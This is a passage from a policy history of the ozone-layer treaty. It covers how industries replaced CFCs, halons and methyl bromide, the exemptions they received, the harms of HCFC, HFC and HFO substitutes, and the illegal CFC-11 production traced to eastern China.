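DuPont's plan to sell more expensive substitutes would work only if its customers went on buying fluorocarbons. Most electronics companies did not. EPA estimated in 2004 what American electronics companies that had once cleaned with ozone-depleting solvents were using instead:

| Method | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| No-clean soldering | 60% |
| Other solvents, mainly HFCs, HCFCs and related compounds | 25% |
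| Water-based cleaning | 10% |
| Terpenes and similar cleaners, followed by water | 5% |

If these shares roughly match the volumes of solvent replaced, the producers kept at most a quarter of this market. A new solvent would have had to sell for four times the price of CFC-113 to bring in the same revenue. Falkner considers the loss a serious political blow as well as an economic one. Governments had relied on the producers to say how quickly CFCs could be phased out, and the producers' own customers had now shown that CFC-113 could be phased out faster than the producers expected.

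The producers did better in precision cleaning of products such as gyroscopes and medical devices, where solvents kept about 80 per cent of the market among former users of ozone-depleting chemicals. Some metalworking companies tried water, found it unsatisfactory and went back to solvents, mostly cheap chlorinated ones. Electronics companies probably had more freedom because they applied the flux themselves and could choose one that did not need removing. Companies cleaning wax or machine oil off metal parts often have less control over what they have to remove.

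By the start of 1996, American solvent users had stockpiled about 53 million pounds of CFC-113, the old solvent, although they had used only 3.3 million pounds the year before.

### Foam food packaging

Makers of foam egg cartons, plates and fast-food boxes used CFCs to blow bubbles in polystyrene. They accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent of American CFC use, but their products were highly visible and easy to do without. Environmental groups already disliked the boxes as litter. After the discovery of the ozone hole, activists, including schoolchildren, began campaigning against McDonald's and other chains. McDonald's and others then warned their suppliers they would stop buying packaging made with CFCs.

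At The Hague, Joseph Bow, the head of the packaging makers' trade association, said its members could keep using CFCs, leave the business, or switch to hydrocarbons or HCFC-22. Political pressure had made CFCs unacceptable, and cost and other factors ruled out hydrocarbons for many companies. HCFC-22 was already on sale, so most of the technical work was done. It still needed approval for use with food, which EPA helped to obtain quickly from the Food and Drug Administration.

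In April 1988, 15 companies agreed to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. They had negotiated with EPA and three environmental groups: Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund. The groups agreed to end their campaign against foam packaging, and the companies agreed to share their methods abroad and to move on to hydrocarbons as soon as they safely could. Bow told the Los Angeles Times that the substitute would cost slightly more, but not enough for consumers to notice.

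The newspaper reported that HCFC-22 would reduce the packaging's ozone depletion potential by 95 per cent, which matches the usual estimate of 0.05 for HCFC-22's potential. Andersen and colleagues give a potential of 0.2, which would make the reduction 80 per cent. By October, Bow was presenting the phase-out as a model of quick, concerted action. The phase-out did not cover all foam packaging, since the plastics industry's trade association was still promising in early 1992 to end CFCs in packaging by 1993.

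DuPont lost much less from this change than from the one in electronics. It had introduced an HCFC-22 product for food packaging in the same month as the agreement, so its customers could give up CFCs and keep buying from it. The packaging makers could switch quickly with little redesign, but they still depended on a chemical that harmed the ozone layer. When governments brought HCFCs under control in 1992, any packaging maker still using HCFC-22 faced a second conversion, while electronics factories that had switched to no-clean soldering had no cleaning solvent left to replace.

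## Halons, asthma inhalers and methyl bromide

Packaging makers could buy HCFC-22, and electronics companies could stop cleaning their boards, but some other users of ozone-depleting chemicals had no ready substitute when their deadlines came. Fire engineers knew of no gas that matched halons. Regulators had approved asthma inhalers only with CFCs, and many farmers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide that no single product could replace. Governments set end dates for all three anyway, and used old stocks and exemptions to meet the remaining need.

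### How halon production ended

Halons put out fires without wetting or short-circuiting what they protect, and they are not very toxic. Halon-1301 flooded closed spaces such as computer rooms, while halon-1211 mostly filled portable extinguishers. According to UNEP's 1989 draft, careful use could cut consumption by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997. Without a substitute, governments that had cut consumption by 60 to 80 per cent might then have to choose between letting the most essential uses continue and accepting a greater risk of fire.

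The same experts noted that many uses of halons were not essential, and this turned out to matter more than the lack of a substitute. Users released much of the gas during training and tests or by accident, not to put out fires. Consumption rose until 1988, but by 1990 it was below the 1986 level, and in 1991 it fell rapidly. UNEP attributed the fall to fewer of these releases and to the use of other kinds of fire protection in new buildings.

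The other resource was the halon already in cylinders. Unlike the CFC in a spray can, halon in a fire system may sit unused for decades, and the owner can sell it when the building closes. The halon experts calculated in 1991 that if production stopped in 1995, existing halon-1301 could maintain the equipment then in service for at least 40 years. Nobody had yet shown that users could organise a system for recycling it, known as a halon bank.

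In Copenhagen, the parties agreed to end halon production in developed countries from January 1994 and set the criteria for essential-use exemptions. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible and acceptable alternative. Even then, a country could make or import new material only if users had taken all economically feasible steps to limit use and emissions and existing stocks could not supply enough of adequate quality.

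Halons were the first chemicals to go through this test. The results are in TEAP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). (TEAP is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the merged expert panel that advises the parties.)

| | Requested for 1994 (tonnes) | Coming out of service in 1994 (tonnes) | World stock at end of 1993 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
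| Halon-1301 | under 200 | 5,400 | 66,000 |
| Halon-1211 | about 85 | 1,200 | 69,000 |

The committee recommended refusing every request because no applicant could show that recycled halon was unavailable. Many requests came from operators of telephone exchanges, computer rooms and control rooms. The committee thought alternatives already existed for these rooms, at least in new buildings, including fast-response sprinklers, inert gases, and fine water mist inside equipment cabinets. Existing rooms were harder to convert.

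The committee also feared that exemptions would slow the search for replacements and discourage users from setting up halon banks. It declined to list essential uses because a list might encourage the users on it to stay dependent on halons.

The organisations with the best case for an exemption had not asked for one. The armed forces of the United States, Britain, Russia and Sweden chose to rely on halon banks, as did NASA, and no manufacturer of civil or military aircraft applied. TEAP thought their example had helped to persuade other users. Andersen and colleagues say that military organisations had come to see ozone depletion as a risk to national security. They also had large stocks, so going without an exemption was easier for them than it would have been for a small airline or telephone company.

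Some governments managed the stocks directly. Australia set up a national halon bank in 1993, which collects surplus gas from decommissioned equipment for critical civilian uses, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. American rules on releases during testing and maintenance took effect only in April 1998, according to *Halon Handling*. Developing countries could produce halons for longer, and world production of halon-1301 ended in 2010, according to Lieb in *Halon Sustainment*.

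### Aircraft and the remaining stock

More than 30 years after the ban in developed countries, aircraft engines and cargo holds still depend on halon-1301. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a presentation to delegates in Bangkok, estimates that the designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. The stock will probably not last that long. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) gives the latest in a series of estimates:

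| Year of estimate | All halon-1301 (tonnes) | Available to other users (tonnes) | When the available stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,700 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Most of the gas is in equipment whose owners intend to keep it, and more than half of the world total is in Japan. When a system leaks or discharges, its owner refills it from the available stock, which therefore shrinks by a much larger percentage than the total.

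The midpoint of the latest range is 2035, which is 40 years after the 1995 end date that the experts assumed in 1991. The match with their estimate is partly luck. They were estimating the needs of equipment then in service, but aircraft makers have kept installing halon in new planes, and developing countries made it until 2010.

In one of TEAP's middle scenarios, aircraft hold about 2,500 tonnes of halon-1301 and lose 12 per cent of it a year to leaks, false alarms and maintenance. That is 300 tonnes a year, more than all the halon-1301 that countries asked for in 1993. The armed forces have between 2,250 and 3,300 tonnes in equipment and perhaps another 1,000 to 2,600 in reserve. These figures are rough because TEAP varies the military total to make its scenarios add up.

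Other sources of halon are disappointing. Consultants once expected scrapped ships to yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over three years. Owners often remove the cylinders before a ship's last voyage, and thieves take others. Some holders have destroyed halon to earn carbon credits. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted this with concern in *Decision XXXVII/4* of November 2025.

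The leading candidate to replace halon in aircraft cargo holds is a blend of carbon dioxide and a bromine compound called 2-BTP. No aircraft maker or aviation authority has approved it for that use, and a proposed European restriction on long-lasting fluorinated chemicals might ban it. TEAP knows of no other new agent in development and expects that one would take at least ten years to reach the market.

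In 2025 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, encouraged governments to consider an essential-use request for halon in cargo holds. The treaty's procedure is poorly suited to such a request, because each country must state its own needs for each year, and a plane registered in one country may need a refill in another. TEAP still thinks existing stocks are sufficient in the near term, the same reason the 1993 requests were refused.

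The Montreal Protocol limits only newly made halon, so airlines could keep using recycled halon without a ruling that aviation is an essential use, although an aerospace industry paper for ICAO attributes their access to such a ruling. Access to recycled halon probably made the 1994 ban tolerable for aviation. It may also explain why the ban did so little to produce a replacement, since aircraft makers could buy recycled halon every year without having to show anyone that they were looking for an alternative. Finding a replacement is also technically hard, so it is difficult to say what additional pressure would have achieved.

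The stocks also damage the ozone layer when they leak. The world had about 66,000 tonnes of halon-1301 at the end of 1993 and has less than half of that now, even though more has been produced since. Companies have destroyed some of the missing gas, but much of it must have escaped. Under the treaty, a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten times as damaging as a tonne of CFC-11.

### Inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a pressurised can that delivers a measured puff of medicine to the lungs. The propellant was a mixture of CFCs, which the patient breathed in along with the drug. In 1991 UNEP cited these inhalers as a clear example of a small but important use that might have no replacement by 1995, or even by 1997.

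HFC-134a was already on sale as a coolant by then, but its safety in a sealed refrigerator did not show that people could safely inhale it several times a day for life, so drug companies had to test it as part of a medicine. They also had to change their formulas, because the ingredients that kept many drugs evenly mixed in CFCs did not dissolve well in HFCs. The new liquid could also alter the dose by affecting the inhaler's valves and rubber seals. Each company then had to run clinical trials for each drug and apply to each country's regulator, so the approval of one asthma drug did not help patients who needed a different one. The first inhalers with HFC-134a reached patients in the mid-1990s, and some later products used another HFC, HFC-227ea.

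Essential-use exemptions allowed CFCs in inhalers after the phase-out, while substitutes were being developed. A government that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to request a quantity, TEAP's medical experts reviewed the request, and the parties agreed by consensus on an amount for a particular year. As HFC inhalers and dry-powder inhalers came onto the market, these requests became harder to justify.

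China's request in 2012 shows how the review worked. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the medical experts concluded that CFCs were no longer essential for some of the products on China's list, because alternatives were available. They declined to recommend CFCs for these products, but suggested that China could still supply them in 2013 from the rest of its allowance, to give patients time to switch. China received the last exemption for inhalers, about 183 tonnes of CFCs for 2015, almost 20 years after the general ban in developed countries.

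Inhaler makers are now replacing the HFCs, which are greenhouse gases that governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. One of the two new propellants is HFC-152a, which was already on sale for other uses in 1988. The other is HFO-1234ze(E), a fluorinated gas that breaks down quickly in the air. In May 2026 TEAP reported that the first inhaler with one of these propellants had gone on sale in Britain "after a major effort over several years". By July, regulators in Australia, Europe and New Zealand had also approved inhalers with HFO-1234ze(E), and at least ten companies were developing products with one of the two gases.

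Pressurised inhalers deliver about 70 per cent of all prescribed doses worldwide, so the second change is large. TEAP is most concerned about small manufacturers in poorer countries, which may lack the licences, money or regulatory expertise to make the change. Even a small price rise can make an inhaler unaffordable for patients there.

### Methyl bromide and critical uses

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, worms, fungi and weeds. Growers injected it into soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other valuable crops, and exporters used it to fumigate grain, fruit and timber.

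The case for controlling methyl bromide depended on its bromine. In 1991 scientists estimated that an atom of bromine in the stratosphere destroys 30 to 120 times as much ozone as an atom of chlorine. They calculated that a 10 per cent reduction in methyl bromide would remove 1.5 parts per trillion of bromine, equivalent to 45 to 180 parts per trillion of chlorine. Ending CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and halons three years early would lower peak chlorine by 200 parts per trillion. Methyl bromide also leaves the air quickly, so a cut would help almost at once. The main doubt was how much of it came from human activity, since the sea and other natural sources also release it.

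The parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992. By mid-1993 the United States had proposed ending its own use by 2000, and Denmark by 1998, with exemptions for essential uses. The treaty eventually set later deadlines, 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones, and Congress postponed the American deadline to match.

The parties created a separate critical-use exemption for methyl bromide, with an easier test, because farmers could not easily claim that strawberries were necessary for health or the functioning of society. A government had to show that losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption" and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that users were limiting emissions, that stocks were insufficient and that research on alternatives was under way.

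The United States made by far the largest requests. Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida lobbied for them, arguing that the alternatives were less reliable and that foreign competitors would gain. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the American government asked for nearly 11,000 tonnes, and the parties allowed about 9,550, or 37 per cent of what the country had used in 1991. Some of this had to come from stocks, because the parties limited new production and imports for these uses to 30 per cent of the 1991 level. That was the same as the general limit for 2004, so the ban did not require the United States to make or import any less in its first year.

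The exemptions shrank after that. The American allowance fell from about 1,000 tonnes in 2012 to 235 tonnes in 2016, its last year. Growers had turned to other fumigants and to plastic sheeting that holds the gas in the soil and so allowed smaller doses. The last critical-use request from any country came in 2025. TEAP estimates that the world has phased out about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide use over 30 years, including the cuts made before the exemptions began.

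### The quarantine exemption

The treaty has always exempted methyl bromide from the phase-out schedule when it is used for quarantine, which means killing particular pests that an importing country wants to keep out, or for routine fumigation just before shipment. Governments do not have to request a quantity or show that alternatives are lacking. They did not agree to report these uses until 1999, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

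Countries still use about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year in this way, with the United States and India accounting for over 40 per cent. Its concentration in the air fell as the controlled uses ended, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. The exemption does not explain all of the slowdown, since unexplained emissions in China may amount to 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

Some quarantine treatments will probably need methyl bromide for a long time. Using it to fumigate goods before shipment is harder to defend. TEAP estimates that this use consumes about 3,000 tonnes a year and thinks virtually all of it has effective alternatives, such as heat, cold or other gases, that are also safer for workers.

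New Zealand cut its use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, partly by stripping bark from logs and by using another fumigant, phosphine, in ships' holds. Stricter limits on the gas in the air around fumigation sites doubled the cost of using it and pushed exporters to capture it after use. At the port of Tauranga, recapture reduced emissions from 40 tonnes of methyl bromide to 0.8 tonnes. The national figure slightly overstates the reduction, because India agreed to fumigate some of the logs on arrival instead.

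### Did exemptions weaken the schedules?

One objection to exemptions is that they reward the users who have tried least to find substitutes. A company that expects an exemption has less reason to look for a substitute, and a well-organised industry can bargain over the terms of a ban. The halon committee made much the same point in 1993, and the case of the American strawberry and tomato growers in 2005 supported it.

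Without exemptions, the use that is hardest to replace sets the phase-out date for all the others. In 1991 the experts thought that developed countries could virtually eliminate CFCs between 1995 and 1997, but they could give no date for inhalers. Under a ban with no exceptions, governments would have had to wait for the drug companies or take medicine away from patients. Most would surely have waited, and refrigerators and car air conditioners would have gone on using CFCs for several more years. The exemption confined the delay to a few products, and the exempted amounts fell as the alternatives improved.

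On balance, the record supports the reply, as long as exemptions expire and users have to argue for them again. The exemptions for inhalers and soil fumigation came up for regular review, and both ended. Aircraft makers using recycled halon and exporters using methyl bromide faced no such review, and they still use these chemicals. The comparison is not quite fair, because governments may have chosen not to review the uses that were hardest to replace.

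Most countries treated methyl bromide in nursery soil as a controlled use, made growers apply for critical-use exemptions, and phased it out. Only the United States classified some of this use as quarantine, which needed no critical-use exemption. In 2009 the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated this quarantine use at up to 1,476 tonnes a year. It appears to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figure for how much remains.

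## Harmful replacements and illegal CFC-11

Exemptions kept some old chemicals in use, and the phase-out brought in new ones that were also harmful. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs. HFCs don't, but they warm the climate, and some of their successors break down into an acid that persists in water. Experts had pointed out the ozone damage from HCFCs and the warming from HFCs before most factories switched, so governments knowingly accepted some harm in exchange for a faster phase-out.

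### Why the first treaty left HCFCs alone

Negotiators left HCFCs out of the 1987 limits, probably because they saw them as substitutes for CFCs. HCFC-22 was already on sale, and a kilogram of it did about a twentieth as much damage to ozone as a kilogram of CFC-12. A limit on HCFCs would have made the CFC cuts harder to meet.

The problem with this reasoning was that HCFC use could grow. By August 1988, Hoffman of EPA and a colleague had calculated that chlorine in the stratosphere would keep rising under the treaty, partly because of chemicals it did not cover. In its 1989 draft, UNEP forecast that even without CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, chlorine would stay slightly above its existing level if HCFCs with an average ozone depletion potential of 0.05 took over more than half the CFC market. If HCFCs took over only a fifth, with an average potential of 0.02, chlorine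 would be slightly below that level in 2050 and would drop below 2 parts per billion some time after 2100, when the ozone hole might be expected to close.

A rough calculation shows why the choice of HCFCs mattered. Replacing half of all CFCs with HCFCs that have an ozone depletion potential of 0.05 would leave 2.5 per cent of the original damage (0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025). But the panels assumed that demand would grow by 3 per cent a year from 1986 to 2050, a 6.6-fold increase that would bring the damage to about 17 per cent of the 1986 level. In the other scenario, the figure is less than 3 per cent.

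The same document called HCFCs "essential" to an early phase-out of CFCs. The two findings are consistent if countries adopt HCFCs quickly and then phase them out, but the 1987 treaty had no means of requiring that second phase-out.

### DuPont's defence of HCFCs

Environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs while Congress was revising the Clean Air Act in 1990. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Its officials told Congress that there would not be enough of any other substitute in time for refrigeration and air conditioning. They also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment, so customers would keep using CFCs for longer and more chlorine would reach the stratosphere than if Congress left HCFCs alone.

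The claim about investment was partly right, since fear of such limits had kept ICI out of new HCFCs. But ICI continued to invest in HFC-134a, so the threat of limits seems to have changed what companies built more than how much they built. DuPont's argument was stronger for rigid insulating foam, where UNEP's technology panel also thought the phase-out depended on HCFCs.

A distant end date was a reasonable answer to the problem because it gave companies time to earn back the cost of a plant. Congress took roughly that approach. The law, as reproduced by the National Agricultural Law Center, puts substances with an ozone depletion potential of 0.2 or more in class I and HCFCs in class II, which had a later phase-out. It included an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs but still defended HCFC-123, whose ozone depletion potential was less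 than 2 per cent of CFC-12's.

EPA's *Phaseout of Class II Ozone-Depleting Substances* gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for the ozone depletion potential of all HCFCs, so Andersen and colleagues' figure of 0.2 for HCFC-22 is probably a mistake.

### Limits on HCFCs, 1990–2007

In London in 1990, the parties labelled HCFCs "transitional substances" and required countries to report them. They also adopted a non-binding resolution to end HCFC use by 2040, and by 2020 if possible. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 set binding limits. BuildingGreen, a trade publication, told builders that the new timetable covered the main near-term substitute for CFCs.

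From 1996, the Protocol capped each developed country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, all weighted by ozone depletion potential. The cap was loose, since a country that had used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989 gained an allowance of 2.8 weighted tonnes, enough for about 56 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a weight of 0.05 (2.8 ÷ 0.05 = 56). Cuts to the cap began in 2004 and were to reach 100 per cent in 2030.

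Developing countries originally had no limit on HCFCs until a freeze in 2016, and their use grew quickly. In September 2007 the parties moved the freeze up to 2013 and added a series of cuts from 2015, leaving only a small amount for servicing old equipment after 2030. They also made the interim cuts for developed countries steeper.

By then the climate had become the main argument for a faster HCFC phase-out. Andersen and colleagues say the old schedule would have been enough to protect the ozone layer. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, was more worried about ozone. Its report (EIA, 2007) cited estimates that a faster phase-out, together with fewer leaks and better disposal of old equipment, could bring recovery forward by as much as 7.1 years. The estimated climate benefit was 17.5 to 25.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, provided that users also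 chose replacements that caused little warming and made their equipment more energy efficient.

DuPont had changed sides and now supported a faster phase-out of HCFCs (Reliable Plant, *DuPont advocates accelerated phaseout of HCFCs*). It had HFCs to sell in their place. The pace still depended heavily on national rules. Andersen and colleagues credit the European Union with moving faster than the United States, where they say a faulty system for allocating allowances encouraged companies to use as much HCFC as they could.

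### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Governments could foresee the warming from HFCs. The 1989 panels had published estimates of it alongside the ozone figures, and noted that the substitutes generally did less harm than CFCs to both the climate and the ozone layer.

The usual measure is global warming potential, the warming that a kilogram of gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The HFC values in the table come from McFarland's *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a 2013 DuPont presentation, and the other two come from Andersen and colleagues. The two sources do not use exactly the same estimates, so small differences between values mean little.

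| Gas or blend | Typical use | Global warming potential | As a share of CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, cars | 10,200 | 100% |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 1,750 | 17% |
| HFC-134a | Refrigerators, cars | 1,430 | 14% |
| HFC-245fa | Insulating foam | 1,020 | 10% |
| HFC-410A | Home air conditioning | 2,088 | 20% |
| HFC-404A | Shop refrigeration | 3,922 | 38% |

Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a therefore cut the warming per kilogram by 86 per cent. The later move from HCFC-22 to HFC-410A in home air conditioners helped the ozone layer, but each kilogram that leaked warmed the climate somewhat more.

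HFC emissions rose rapidly in the 2000s as more people bought cooling equipment. Rabe (2026) estimates that this rise offset about a tenth of the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limiting HFC production under the protocol. Officials of the UN climate convention objected because the convention already covered HFCs, though only through measures to reduce emissions.

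The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in Rwanda in October 2016 to reduce the use of HFCs without ending it. Developed countries began with a 10 per cent cut in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, including India, starts later and must make an 85 per cent cut by 2047. By January 2026, 172 parties had ratified the amendment.

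The limits work like those for CFCs, except that officials weight each gas by its warming potential. Cutting a tonne of HFC-404A counts as much as cutting 2.7 tonnes of HFC-134a, so a country has good reason to start with supermarkets, which use HFC-404A in their refrigeration. This flexibility was useful because the alternatives were better for some uses than for others. In 2013 McFarland listed options that would cut warming by more than 90 per cent in cars and refrigerators, but only by 50 to 75 per cent in home air conditioning. DuPont nevertheless supported an amendment. McFarland wrote that business was "comfortable with the Montreal Protocol" and would gain a predictable timetable, and DuPont also had a new range of refrigerants to sell.

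The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) repeats an estimate from the 2022 scientific assessment that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

### What patents show about Kigali

When governments restrict a chemical, a company with patents on it might lose money, and one with patents on a substitute might gain. Roger (2025) tried to measure both effects for the Kigali Amendment in *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation*.

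Owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to stop paying once it is worth less to them than the fee, so renewals are evidence of a patent's value. Roger compared patents that mention regulated HFCs, patents that mention their cleaner substitutes, and similar patents that mention neither. He then used two statistical models of the renewal decision to convert the differences into monetary values. He found average private gains of up to €40,000 per cohort of patents, and no losses. An earlier version, Roger (2023), reported substantial gains and "little" loss.

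This is encouraging for anyone who fears that an environmental treaty will destroy the value of existing technology. But the finding covers only what patents were worth to their owners, not the cost of new factories or what customers paid. The model also assumes that owners did not anticipate the regulation. That is hard to believe of DuPont, which had endorsed an HFC amendment three years before Kigali. If owners had already adjusted, the comparison may miss part of the effect. The slow schedule may also partly explain the lack of losses, since HFC patents could earn money for years after the signing.

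### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

The chemical companies' main replacements for HFCs are hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). An HFO molecule has a double bond between two carbon atoms, which reactive molecules in the air attack easily. HFO-1234yf, the gas used in new car air conditioners, lasts only a couple of weeks in the air, compared with about 14 years for HFC-134a. McFarland gives it a warming potential of about 4, which is 99.7 per cent lower than that of HFC-134a.

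The disagreement is over the breakdown products of HFO-1234yf (CF₃CF=CH₂). It breaks down into CF₃COF, which reacts with water in clouds to form trifluoroacetic acid (TFA, CF₃COOH). Rain carries the acid to the ground, where it hardly breaks down. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but only from a minority of its molecules, so switching cars from HFC-134a to HFO-1234yf increased the amount of acid formed per kilogram of refrigerant several times over.

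Producers and their critics largely agree that TFA has low toxicity at current environmental levels. But critics argue that the levels keep rising, that water companies have no cheap way to remove TFA, and that if it later proved harmful, stopping emissions would not remove what had already been released. In 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. TFA is also one of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, known as PFAS, that the EU is considering restricting. The restriction could cover the HFOs that produce TFA. A consultation on the economics of the plan drew 3,511 comments in spring 2026, according to EFCTC (2026), the newsletter of Europe's fluorocarbon producers.

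A smaller argument concerns climate. Garavagno and colleagues reported in 2025 that HFOs and related gases react with ozone to produce traces of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and even of a CFC. The producers reply in EFCTC's *Recent paper on reaction of HFOs and HCFOs with ozone* that the amounts are too small to matter for warming. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the amounts would have to be very large to cancel a 99.7 per cent reduction.

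Making the new gases may be a bigger problem, because some of the feedstock exempt from the Protocol goes into HFCs and HFOs. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, researchers now project that emissions will equal 3.6 per cent of feedstock production, seven times the earlier estimate. They say this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

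Hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide produce no TFA and need no such feedstock, but hydrocarbons are flammable, ammonia is toxic, and carbon dioxide is hard to use at ordinary pressures.

### The climate without the phase-out

The harm from HFCs looks smaller beside the harm from the chemicals they replaced. *The global search*, the history by Andersen and colleagues, estimates that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol was avoiding about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, five or six times the reduction that the Kyoto climate treaty aimed for in its first period. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) gives a much higher range, 24 to 76 billion tonnes a year, but that includes reductions from the boycotts and national bans that followed the 1974 warning.

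The treaty's benefit is about 0.5 to 1 °C of avoided warming by the middle of this century, according to the 2022 assessment quoted in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). The assessment calls its comparison extreme because it assumes that CFC use would have grown without any control. Some users would surely have stopped using CFCs anyway, as electronics companies did when they found cheaper methods. But even a much smaller benefit would exceed the loss from HFCs if Rabe's figure of a tenth is about right.

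Waiting for something better than HFC-134a would probably have caused more warming than adopting it. A tonne of CFC-12 causes about seven times as much warming as a tonne of HFC-134a (10,200 ÷ 1,430 = 7.1). HFO-1234yf reached cars some twenty years after HFC-134a did. Keeping CFC-12 in cars until then would have caused as much warming as about 140 years of HFC-134a at the same rate of emissions, and it would have done more damage to the ozone layer. Chemists might have found the HFO sooner if governments had ruled out HFCs, but they would have had to find it much sooner for waiting to cause less warming.

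The case for HFCs is weaker where a better substitute was already available, as hydrocarbons were for household refrigerators. Andersen and colleagues report that an international assessment in 2005 found HFCs being used where there were better alternatives. They think some of the treaty's technical committees favoured fluorocarbons and underrated flammable coolants. They also regret that the Multilateral Fund paid for compliance but often refused to pay for more efficient equipment. By their count, only 15 per cent of the old uses went to HFCs, but a fund that took climate into account could probably have reduced that share without slowing the phase-out.

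### CFC-11 returns

The ban on CFCs took effect in developing countries in 2010, and after that governments reported virtually no new production of CFC-11 for foam or cooling. Its concentration in the air should have fallen faster as the CFC-11 left in old foam and equipment ran out. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 per cent. Leaks from old buildings and refrigerators could not easily explain a rise that size, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

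That summer, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to blow polyurethane foam, mostly for insulation. The companies said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase in emissions, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because large parts of the world have no monitoring station near enough.

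The treaty's own success helped create the motive for using illegal CFC-11. Chinese foam makers had switched from CFC-11 to HCFC-141b, which the faster schedule of 2007 then began to restrict too. As legal supplies tightened, the banned chemical was cheaper. CFC-11 is also fairly easy to make. A small plant needs only hydrogen fluoride and carbon tetrachloride, which factories may legally produce as feedstock (CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl). Hydrocarbons would have been a cheap and lasting replacement, but small workshops might not have been able to afford the fire protection.

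China inspected more than a thousand foam companies in 2018, shut down illegal producers and tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride. Its officials said the quantities they found were too small to explain the emissions, and the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. The illegal trade shrank quickly. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level, accounting for more than half of the global fall.

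A ban needs enforcement as long as the banned product is cheaper to make, and a buyer cannot tell by looking at a foam panel which gas is inside. Foam makers had a reason to return to CFC-11 every time they bought supplies, unlike electronics companies that had saved money by giving up cleaning and had no reason to return to CFC-113. The treaty relied on governments to report their own production, and those reports showed nothing wrong. Independent air measurements exposed the cheating about five years after it began. This was possible only because CFC-11 emissions eventually become detectable in the atmosphere, even if a factory hides its production.

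Most of the illegally produced CFC-11 may still be in foam and other products, from which it will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the amount held in these products.

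## Whether the treaty produced the substitutes, and what the phase-out cost

Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, which suggests that substitutes needed a rule to keep their market. Scholars disagree about whether the treaty also led to the substitutes' development. Governments took little risk in promising to cut CFCs if companies already had replacements ready in 1987. But if the treaty produced the replacements, then governments can sometimes get a technology developed by committing to a result that requires it.

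### The competing accounts

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited the treaty with "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua notes that Benedick supports this only with articles from *The New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine.

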